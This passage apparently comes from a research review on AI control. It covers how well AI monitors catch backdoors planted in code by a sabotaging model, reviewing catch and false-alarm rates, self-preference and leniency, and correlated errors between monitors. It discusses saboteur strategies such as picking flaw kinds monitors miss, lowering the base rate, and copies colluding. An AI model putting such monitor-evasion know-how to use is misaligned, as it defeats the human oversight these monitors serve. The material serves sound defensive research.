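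A larger test with the same mix of backdoors would give a more precise estimate of the 80 per cent, but that figure would be just as wrong for this saboteur. The 3/n rule has the same limitation, because it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the trials. A more cautious report gives the catch rate for each kind of backdoor separately and emphasises the lowest, though each kind then needs enough trials of its own.

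The lowest rate may understate how often the monitor would catch a saboteur. The saboteur has to know or guess which kind the monitor handles badly, and a wrong guess could make it easier to catch than the average suggests. But the test may leave out the best attack, just as a red team may fail to find it. The National Research Council had a similar worry about polygraph tests of serious spies, who have the motive and the means to prepare. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, only one of which included attackers who adapted to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues' own experiments assume attackers who do not adapt.

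The saboteur also controls the base rate. If it plants one backdoor instead of ten among 10,000 programs, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of backdoors still raises about 90 false alarms and has a one in five chance of missing the backdoor. Inspectors would have to check every flagged program to find, at most, one backdoor.

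## How well AI systems find flaws planted in code

A monitor can give a backdoor a high suspicion score for the right reason only if it can detect that the code is flawed. In 2023 it was doubtful whether models could detect even ordinary errors in short programs.

### Models of the GPT-4 period

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this ability with CodeJudge-Eval, a benchmark they built from the APPS test set. They had 16 language models, including GPT-4, write a solution to each of the 5,000 problems, and ran every solution on that problem's tests. To make the verdicts more reliable, they kept only the 457 problems that had the most tests for their level of difficulty. For each problem they kept one program per type of outcome, which left 1,860 programs.

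Twelve models read these programs without running them and chose a verdict on each. The easiest version of the task had three verdicts: the program is correct, it has a syntax error that stops it from starting, or it runs but has other errors. The hardest version had nine, which distinguished wrong answers, crashes, slow running and combinations of these.

In the easy version, 81 per cent of the programs belonged in the third group. GPT-4o chose the right verdict 84 per cent of the time, which sounds good until one notices that always answering "has errors" would score 81. Zhao and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called macro F1, which gives each verdict equal weight however rare it is. For a single verdict,

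F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's uses of that verdict that are right, and R is the share of programs deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro F1 is the average over all the verdicts, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Judge | Right verdicts, three choices | Macro F1, three choices | Macro F1, nine choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34% | 26 | 11 |
| Always the commonest verdict | 81% | 30 | 5 |
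| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 38 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 51 | 19 |

Models that could solve a problem did not reliably judge other programs written for it. A copy of the model that wrote a program may therefore not understand that program, even though it could have written it. Some of the weakness came from the prompt. Adding one worked example raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 14 points, but adding more lowered it again.

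GPT-4 was not among the judges. The scores do not measure how well any of the models would have ranked programs by how suspicious they seemed. A model that often picks the wrong verdict might still rate faulty programs as more suspicious on average, and a monitor needs only that ranking when a limited number of programs can be checked.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

A much larger test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. The systems combined language models with older tools, mainly fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs to find ones that crash it.

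Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, a systematic analysis. Its authors include members of the winning team and of a company that helped organise the contest. The organisers took real projects, such as the download tool curl, and wrote most of the flaws by hand. They took ideas from old flaws but did not copy them, so that models could not recall the answers from training. A few were real flaws found during the preparations.

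In 32 of the 48 scored tasks in the final, a system received a recent change to the code and looked for a flaw there. In the other 16, it searched a whole project, which could contain millions of lines. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw.

To claim a find, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and the organisers ran that input to confirm the flaw. They tested each repair against their own inputs and every team's inputs for that flaw, and checked that the program still worked normally. A successful find in this contest was therefore a demonstrated fault, whereas a monitor's score is an unconfirmed judgement.

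DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, the systems together found 22 planted flaws in five projects and repaired 15. There were 59 to find, so they found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. In the final a year later, seven teams together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Published percentages for the final differ because DARPA changed its count of planted flaws. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides by contest manager Carney, gave a total of 70, which makes 77 per cent found and 61 per cent repaired. A correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lowers the total to 63, so the correct shares are 86 per cent found and 68 per cent repaired.

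The number of challenges also differs between sources. Carney counted 53 challenges in 28 code repositories, while Zhang and colleagues counted 48 in 24. They left out five that earned no points because the organisers had not supplied a harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test. The seven flaws that DARPA dropped may have belonged to those five challenges, but neither source confirms this. DARPA's article uses "63 challenges" to mean 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues also counted 25 real flaws instead of 18.

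Better language models cannot explain all of the rise from 37 to 86 per cent, because other things changed between the semifinal and the final. The final used new projects and flaws, and the teams had had another year to work on their systems. Each team also ran its system on its own cloud computers in the final, with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language-model credit, whereas the semifinal had confined the systems to a restrictive test environment. Both percentages count flaws found by any team, so a developer who used only one of these systems should expect to find a smaller share.

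### What drove the results and what the systems missed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the contest. Team Atlanta won with 393 points against 219 for the runner-up. It gained most of its lead after close rivals' systems had stopped working, the second-place team's after the third of the seven phases and the third-place team's after the fourth. This explanation calls for some caution because the winners took part in the analysis, but the activity records support it.

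To see how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on each one under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of 40 found in C projects but only 4 of 23 in Java projects. Some of the C flaws were deliberately easy because the organisers wanted to test repairs.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the language models' ability to understand code. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system was shown which lines had changed. This is encouraging for monitoring, since a monitor is also given a specific piece of code to examine. In the 2023 experiment, that code was a program short enough to read in full.

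The totals imply that every team missed nine flaws, and plain fuzzing could find only two of them. The systems missed some flaws because disks filled up, software was incompatible, or valid finds were discarded as duplicates. Other flaws were beyond the systems' abilities. Finding two in curl required exact calculations that the language models kept getting wrong, and in one Java project, shallow faults kept stopping the program before a system could reach the deeper ones.

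The contest results don't include a false alarm rate of the kind used for monitors. Carney reports the share of each team's submissions that were correct, which ranged from 43 to 95 per cent, but this covers repairs and other entries as well as reported flaws. The rules also penalised errors lightly, multiplying a team's points on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. A team that was wrong half the time therefore lost only about 6 per cent of its points.

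In one side task, which was closer to a monitor's work, the teams had to judge whether 13 reports of flaws were genuine. Eight were genuine and five were false. The most successful team judged 10 correctly, two more than it would have by calling every report genuine. With so few reports, that difference could easily be luck.

By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the contest's finalists had used their systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, though they first had to adapt the systems, which they had designed to find planted flaws.

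### Code review by the models of 2026

The best recent figures on false alarms come from *The state of AI for security*, a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on its Deception Benchmark. The benchmark scores models on 9,695 code samples. About half have a real vulnerability, and the rest look dangerous but are safe. In some pairs the code is identical, and only the description of the surrounding system shows whether an attack would work. Each model gets one pass and cannot run anything.

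AWS tested 12 models with two sets of instructions. One asked directly for a verdict, and the other asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. No model kept both its misses and its false alarms below 10 per cent under either. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Instructions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 94.8% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof | 83.2% | 24.9% |
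| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 99.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof | 76.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof | 66.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Proof | 55.8% | 10.2% |

The high catch rates under direct questioning are nearly useless because most of the models flag almost all code as vulnerable. At Claude Opus 5's rates under direct questioning, checking 10,000 programs, ten of them with backdoors, would produce about 4,150 false alarms. GPT-5.4 with the proof instructions would produce about 1,000, ten times the limit of 100 inspections, and would miss three or four of the ten backdoors.

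Detectors would do better on ordinary code than these rates suggest, because AWS wrote the safe samples to deceive models and discarded any sample that models classified easily. Detectors also did much worse on the hard negatives that Abbasi and colleagues used than on typical cases. The labels seem sound, since reviewers found no errors in 100 randomly chosen samples, which by the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 3 per cent. AWS did not test GPT-6 Astra, which had come out by the time of the report.

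Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes results on real software. The company scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

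The 90.6 per cent is the share of flags that were real, and it does not conflict with AWS's false alarm rates. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from it because Anthropic does not say how much harmless code the model examined, or a catch rate because the number of flaws in those projects is unknown. The procedures also differed. Anthropic's scanning tools have the model triage its findings before it writes a report, while AWS allowed a single reading.

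Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts Anthropic's figure that more than 90 per cent of the findings are real, because more had been withdrawn than fixed. After about five months, he counted 202 fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger. But the ledger held 2,736 findings, so the withdrawn and duplicate ones make up 9 per cent, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure. Most of the rest had no final outcome yet, so that share could still grow. Garrity also mentions that the maintainer of curl received five findings from Mythos, of which one was a real vulnerability and three were false.

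Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports the cleanest result. It describes a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents, built on several models, that propose flaws, debate them and try to prove them. On a private test driver (a piece of low-level system software), the system found all 21 planted flaws with no false alarms. However, a perfect score on 21 flaws is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 13 per cent, and Microsoft was testing its own product. The system also found 96 per cent of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and all of those in another, but some of these old cases may have been in the models' training data.

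Such results can also change from run to run. The security company Snyk (2026) repeated identical reviews five times, and half of the findings that its own scanner had not listed appeared in only one run.

Comparing these results suggests that procedure matters a great deal. A model that can run code can confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it, which removes many false alarms. AWS points out that no such test can confirm that code is safe. Triggering a flaw also does not show that anyone planted it deliberately, so a backdoor monitor would still have to distinguish sabotage from honest error, or flag both.

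### Accidents, planted flaws and real opponents

None of these results measures how well models find flaws that a capable opponent has hidden. The programs in CodeJudge-Eval contain errors that language models made by accident, and Anthropic's scan covers errors made by human programmers. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did plant flaws, but they wanted a fair contest in which good systems would succeed.

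| Evidence | Origin of the flaws | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Accidents by language models | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| DARPA, 2025 final | Mostly planted by organisers | 86%, seven teams pooled | No rate |
| AWS, direct | Written for the test | 95–100% | 41.5–99% of safe samples |
| AWS, proof | Written for the test | 56–93% | 10–64% of safe samples |
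| Microsoft | Planted by the company | 21 of 21 | None reported |
| Anthropic | Accidents by programmers | Unknown | 9% of checked findings |

Zhang and colleagues mention four planted flaws in the contest that were literally backdoors. Three were in the style of hacking puzzles and could be fixed by deleting them. They carried a label in the code that gave them away, which a real saboteur would not add. The fourth was disguised, and neither the teams nor the two repair programs that Zhang and colleagues tested repaired it. Four cases are far too few to estimate a catch rate for backdoors.

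The AWS samples come closest to a saboteur's work, because the builders kept revising them until they were difficult for models. But a saboteur would care only about flaws that models miss, while the builders also wanted safe code that models wrongly flag. Most of the models' mistakes under direct questioning were false alarms of this kind.

A high score on accidental or planted flaws is therefore necessary for a good monitor but not sufficient. If a model often overlooks flaws that nobody tried to hide, there is little reason to expect it to find hidden ones. A separate problem is whether planted flaws can be made realistic enough to stand in for hidden ones.

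### When the gap between models widens

A trusted monitor's usefulness depends on how much worse it is at reading code than the model it watches. In the most striking comparison, reported by Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year.

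If a gap of that size held for backdoors, a monitor one generation older than the model it checks could miss most of the backdoors the newer model can find, and presumably many of those it could write. But the two searches covered different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the second. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and complains that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check. Anthropic says that many generally available models find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. That would make them weaker monitors, because a capable saboteur would pick sophisticated flaws.

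The AWS results show no such steady advance. With the proof instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, gave the right verdict on 72 per cent of the samples, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only 59 per cent. The way AWS built the test may partly explain that ranking. AWS discarded samples that frontier models found easy, which lowers the scores of those models and similar ones more than the score of an older model with different weaknesses.

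Tools and careful engineering can partly make up for a weaker model. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in the AI Cyber Challenge, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and used mid-priced ones on small, well-defined subtasks. A developer could similarly support a trusted monitor by letting it run the code, giving it more time and having it examine one change at a time. This works best when the monitor lacks evidence. AWS warns that more passes will not supply knowledge a model lacks, so this support helps less when the monitor lacks the knowledge to analyze the code.

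As the gap widens, a developer has to spend more on a trusted monitor to maintain its catch rate, and at some point the extra spending may stop helping. A copy of the untrusted model then becomes more attractive as a monitor, but this is also when the developer is least able to check its verdicts. The developer can look for that point by testing older and newer models on the same difficult flaws, with the same tools and checking budget. General coding scores are a poor substitute because CodeJudge-Eval showed that a model's skill at writing programs can differ from its skill at judging them.

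## Whether a model is lenient towards its own work

A copy of the model that wrote the code could let a backdoor through without intending to, because it rates code like its own too highly. Most research on this bias comes from outside AI control. Companies use language models to grade other models' answers and to produce training signals, and a model that favours its own output would distort both.

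### Recognising and preferring one's own text

The best-known early evidence comes from news summaries. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each summarised the articles. In one test, a model saw two unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and was asked to choose the better one. In another, it was asked to choose the one it had written. The paper calls this ability self-recognition, a term that describes only behaviour and does not imply that a model has any notion of itself.

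They asked each question twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and averaged the model's confidence. This was necessary because GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 per cent of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so in 89 per cent.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, using 500 articles from one of two collections. Recognition rose above 90 per cent, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose with it. The relationship was roughly linear, even when the test articles came from the other collection.

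This might mean that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. To rule out some other explanations, Panickssery and colleagues trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, and found the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. They also labelled summaries with false authors. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured whichever summary carried their own name, but on CNN/DailyMail the labels made no clear difference. The researchers concede that this doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

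### When the preference is correct

A model that prefers its own answer may be right. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, a fair judge would favour GPT-4's summaries too, and Panickssery and colleagues did not control for quality. Their results are a partial answer to this objection. If two models agreed about the quality of their summaries, their preferences for their own work would add up to 100 per cent, such as 70 and 30. The actual sums were higher, so on some articles both models preferred their own summary. But this could also happen if each model had its own idea of a good summary and wrote to match it.

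Tasks with checkable answers remove much of this difficulty. Chen, Wei and colleagues' *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and short programming problems whose solutions could be run. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right, a model's preference for its own answer counted as justified if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

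They report two measures. The first is the share of a model's preferences for its own answers that were justified. The second covers only the cases where the model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, and gives the share in which it still preferred its own. Some of their results on code are:

| Judge | Justified share of preferences for its own code | Own wrong program preferred to a right one |
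|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 63% |

Both figures can be high at once because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own program with another on 100 problems, and its own is the right one on 90 and the wrong one on 10. If it prefers its own on 81 of the 90 and 6 of the 10, then 81 of its 87 preferences for itself (93 per cent) are justified, but it also prefers its own program in 60 per cent of the cases where that program is wrong.

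The second figure matters more for monitoring, since a monitor has to notice when code is bad. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models backed their own wrong answers on mathematics and factual questions more often than weaker models did, though the trend was weaker on code. Models that solved more of the programming problems were better judges overall, but even the best picked the right program only 77 per cent of the time.

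### A control for the quality of the judge

A model that backs its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. Since it got the problem wrong, it probably finds the problem hard, and so may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues designed a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

They start with a preference score, which is the probability the judge gives to voting for its own answer over a rival's. They average it over all problems and subtract the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of problems on which its answer really is the better one:

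bias = average preference for own answer − share of problems where own answer is better.

Suppose the judge's answer is better on 70 of 100 problems. Its average preference for its own answer is 90 per cent on those 70 and 40 per cent on the other 30, where its answer is worse. Its average preference across all 100 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 per cent. Its bias is 5 points, the difference between that average and the 70 per cent of problems on which its answer is better.

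Those 5 points are the difference between two opposite errors. The judge gives its wrong answers 12 points too many (0.3 × 0.4) and its right answers 7 points too few (0.7 × 0.1). Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on the 30 problems where the judge's own answer was wrong.

For each of these problems, they replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer by another model and keep the rival's better answer as it was. The judge compares the two again, but now neither is its own. The measure of self-preference is the difference:

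excess = preference for own wrong answer − preference for another model's wrong answer.

If the judge in the example gives the other models' wrong answers 36 per cent, the excess is only 4 points, and the other 36 come from the difficulty of the problems. If it gives them 10 per cent, the excess is 30 points, so most of the original 40 depends on who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 16 models and 9 datasets, repeating four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and in 44 per cent the excess was zero or negative. On the same kind of programming problems as before, only some judges still showed the bias. The third column below is calculated by subtraction.

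| Judge | Preference for own wrong program | Preference for others' wrong programs | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0% | 28.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |

Llama 3.2 3B looked biased only because it was a poor judge of hard problems. Qwen2.5 72B scored its own wrong programs about 10 points higher than other models' wrong programs, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. These percentages are lower than those of Chen and colleagues partly because they are averages of the judge's probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues count final verdicts.

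Across the eleven judges tested on code, the average preference for a judge's own wrong program was 33 per cent before the control, and the excess after the control was about 4 percentage points. The excess tended to be larger for larger models, which is a concern for AI control, where the monitor is a copy of the most capable model. But larger models also make fewer mistakes to study, and the figure for Qwen2.5 72B rests on 45 wrong answers. All of these judges are also far weaker than the models of 2026.

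### What the 89.6 per cent means

According to the study's introduction, the judges' uncertainty explains an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. The conclusion likewise puts the share that exceeds the control at 10.4 per cent. The abstract, however, describes the results that stay significant as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias remained.

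The detailed results support the introduction. They give the share of the apparent bias that the control removes for each judge on each dataset, and the average is 89.6 per cent without the news summaries. This average slightly overstates the effect, because a result that falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100 per cent. On simple averages, a model's preference for its own inferior answer falls from 39 per cent to an excess of about 5 points, a reduction of 88 per cent.

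On the news summaries, GPT-4's bias reversed. It gave other models' inferior summaries about 18 points more than its own on CNN/DailyMail, and 23 points more on XSUM. This weakens the older finding but does not show that GPT-4 was harsh towards its own work. The other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and a summary that is worse than another model's can still be better than GPT-4's. This is less of a problem with code because tests can be used to identify wrong programs, although some wrong programs are closer to right than others.

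### Reasoning, style and later results

Letting the judge reason before its verdict may help. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 14B backed its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 60 per cent of the time when it gave its verdict at once, but 27 per cent when it first reasoned step by step. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the wrong-answer control, found a less consistent benefit. Only one of their five reasoning judges kept a significant excess on code, of about 4 points, but on mathematics two Qwen models had a larger excess with reasoning than without. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found some self-preference in models trained specifically to reason, though it compared their verdicts with those of neutral judges instead of using the control.

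A later paper, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), uses human judgments of text in several languages as its standard of comparison. It measures how much more a judge favors a model than humans do, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated judges. After this subtraction, most pairs of a judge and a model from the same family still showed some bias.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up the research on whether models favour their own work as showing a real but small effect that varies between models and depends largely on style. In one study it cites, Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own work and nine were biased against it. A developer therefore can't assume that a given model is lenient towards its own work, or infer how lenient it is from results on another model.

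### Models that judge their own code

Style also explains much of the effect on code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two unlabelled solutions to simple programming problems, and used a third model's choices on the same pairs as a neutral baseline. A Claude model favoured its own code over DeepSeek's by about 12 points more than the third model did. The two models' combined self-preference was just as strong on problems where both solutions passed or both failed, so better code does not explain the preference.

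A preference for documented code explains much of the models' preference for their own work. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description of what the code does), Claude chose that solution 84 per cent of the time. Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which also had docstrings. DeepSeek wrote terse code and preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. Once the experimenters put all the code into a uniform style, no model showed a significant preference for its own.

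A model can also be lenient because of where the code appears in a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and several Claude models, on tasks such as rating their own fixes for software projects. A model rated the same fix either in the conversation where it had written the fix or in a new conversation where the fix was presented as a user's message. Because the code was identical, its quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

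The AUROC for telling fixes that passed their tests from fixes that failed was 0.99 when the model rated them in the new conversation, and 0.89 when it rated each fix in the same reply, right after writing it. This means a wrong fix outscored a right one in about 1 of 100 random pairs in the new conversation and 11 of 100 in the same reply. The 0.99 is much better than models usually achieve when they review code, so it probably reflects the choice of fixes. The drop is more informative, and it came mainly from higher ratings for wrong fixes. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe change when they judged it as their own earlier work.

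Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Models were substantially more lenient only when the conversation itself implied that they had written the code. This leniency was much weaker, or absent, when another model had actually written it. A developer who tests such a monitor on a fixed set of programs written by others will therefore overestimate how well it judges its own code. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the leniency.

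Poor reviews may not be due to self-preference. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten current models review 1,090 wrong implementations, 109 from each model, and 1,090 correct ones. The four Claude models and three others accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong code. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter, but they also rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct code. Every reviewer rejected wrong code more often than correct code, but by at most 15 percentage points. A reviewer that accepts nearly all wrong code will accept its own too, so a test that included only its own code would make it look biased towards itself.

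*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model resists proven corrections to its own draft more than a fresh model does, and found little or no such effect in four models. Direct comparisons between self-review and review by a different model are harder to find. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the two on 30 pieces of work, apparently all by Claude Opus 4.6. But its records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check them against what the reviewers wrote.

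### A copy as monitor

The copies of GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment shared no memory, so the checker was in a similar position to a model judging its own work in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that leniency was weak in that case. The experiment therefore avoided the largest leniency effect found so far, which still affects developers who take the cheaper option of asking a coding agent to check its own work at the end of the same session.

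A monitor that reads one program at a time is also less likely to recognise its own work. When Panickssery and colleagues showed three models a single summary instead of a pair, all three were worse at recognising their own. GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to some extent, but it was very unlikely to call any summary its own, even those it had written.

Some preference for familiar style probably remains, but its effect on safety depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a monitor takes two points off the suspicion score of every program in its own style, and a single model wrote all the programs, the ranking stays the same, so people who inspect the 100 highest scores will see the same programs. But a fixed threshold would flag fewer programs. If some programs come from a trusted model and others from an untrusted one, a monitor that is a copy of the untrusted model would give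 the untrusted model's programs lower scores. That would move the trusted model's programs up the list, and people would use more of their inspections on the code that needs them least.

Leniency does more damage when it is greater for bad code, as it was in the work of Khullar and colleagues. Suppose a program with a backdoor would get a suspicion score of 7 and an odd but harmless one would get 6. If leniency lowers the first score by three points and the second by one, the scores become 4 and 5, and the harmless program ranks as more suspicious.

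None of these studies measured leniency towards deliberate backdoors. The extra leniency they found towards a model's own wrong answers may be a poor guide, because a model that makes a mistake may repeat the faulty reasoning when it checks the result (different models also give some of the same wrong answers). A backdoor does not come from faulty reasoning, so a copy checking it has no such error to repeat. But a backdoor written in the copy's own style may look more ordinary to it than to another monitor.

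A developer can adapt the control of Roytburg and colleagues to measure this. The developer gives the copy backdoored programs by its own model and by other models, for the same problems and with equally well-hidden flaws, and compares the catch rates. A second monitor of similar strength should check the same programs, in case one set is easier than the other. Suppose the second monitor catches 75 per cent of the backdoors in each set, and the copy catches 60 per cent of its own model's. If the copy also catches 60 per cent of the other models' backdoors, it is worse than the second monitor at finding backdoors in general. If it catches 75 per cent of them, it is lenient towards its own model's code by about 15 points.

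Even that result would not show collusion, because a preference for familiar style could produce the same gap without any intent. Khullar and colleagues found failures that resemble collusion in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, and concluded that such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming. Evidence for collusion would have to show that the copy noticed the flaw and deliberately gave it a low suspicion score.

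Starting a new conversation and putting the code into a uniform style are easy ways to reduce unintentional leniency, but neither removes a copy's reason to collude.

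## Errors that copies and related models share

A monitor that is neither lenient nor colluding will still miss some backdoors, and a developer may add a second monitor to catch them. The second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same backdoors as the first. Suppose each monitor misses 20 per cent of backdoors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of what the first misses, 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, get past both. That is three times as many, although each monitor still catches 80 per cent on its own.

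A correlation coefficient expresses this overlap as one number, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same flaws. If each monitor misses a share m of the flaws and the correlation is r, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m at 20 per cent, the results are:

| Correlation | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Share of all flaws that both miss |
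|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

### How much copies differ

Copies of one model can write quite different programs for the same request, because language models pick each word partly at random. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, asked ChatGPT five times to solve each of 829 programming problems, 500 of them from the APPS benchmark. For 51 per cent of the APPS problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. For about 10 per cent, one program passed every test while another failed every test.

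The 51 per cent figure overstates how different the programs usually were, because one program that always crashes is enough to prevent all five from agreeing. On average, two programs for the same APPS problem gave the same output on 47 per cent of tests. Even with the randomness setting at zero, 27 per cent of the APPS problems had no test on which all five programs gave the same output.

A second copy may therefore catch something that the first overlooked by chance, but some errors recur in almost every run. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, without the passages that the questions were about. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Averaging the suspicion scores of several copies would reduce chance variation but would not correct an error that nearly every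 copy makes.

### When different models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make different errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the second contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

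Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. A HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would produce 13% agreement, and the average was 42%. The résumés have no correct answers, so for those they measured the correlation between the models' departures from the human ratings. It was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

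Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how agreement changes with one feature of a pair of models when the others stay fixed. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, where many developers keep the architecture secret, a shared developer added 2.2 points. The estimate for the résumés was similar, but it could be due to chance.

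More accurate models also shared more errors. On HELM, the regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. That 14-point increase is about six times the effect of a shared developer. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 points, less than a shared developer did. On both datasets, a company that wants a strong outside monitor for a strong model has to choose from the pairs that tend to share the most errors.

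These features explain only 34 to 61 per cent of the variation between pairs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them, so a developer cannot rely on company names to tell which models are independent.

The questions themselves may explain part of the link with accuracy. Strong models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong option, or on questions where the answer key is wrong. Bradley compared 37 models on a similar test and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. He considers such cases exceptional, but they would inflate agreement more among the most accurate models than among the others.

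### Why a judge overrates weaker models

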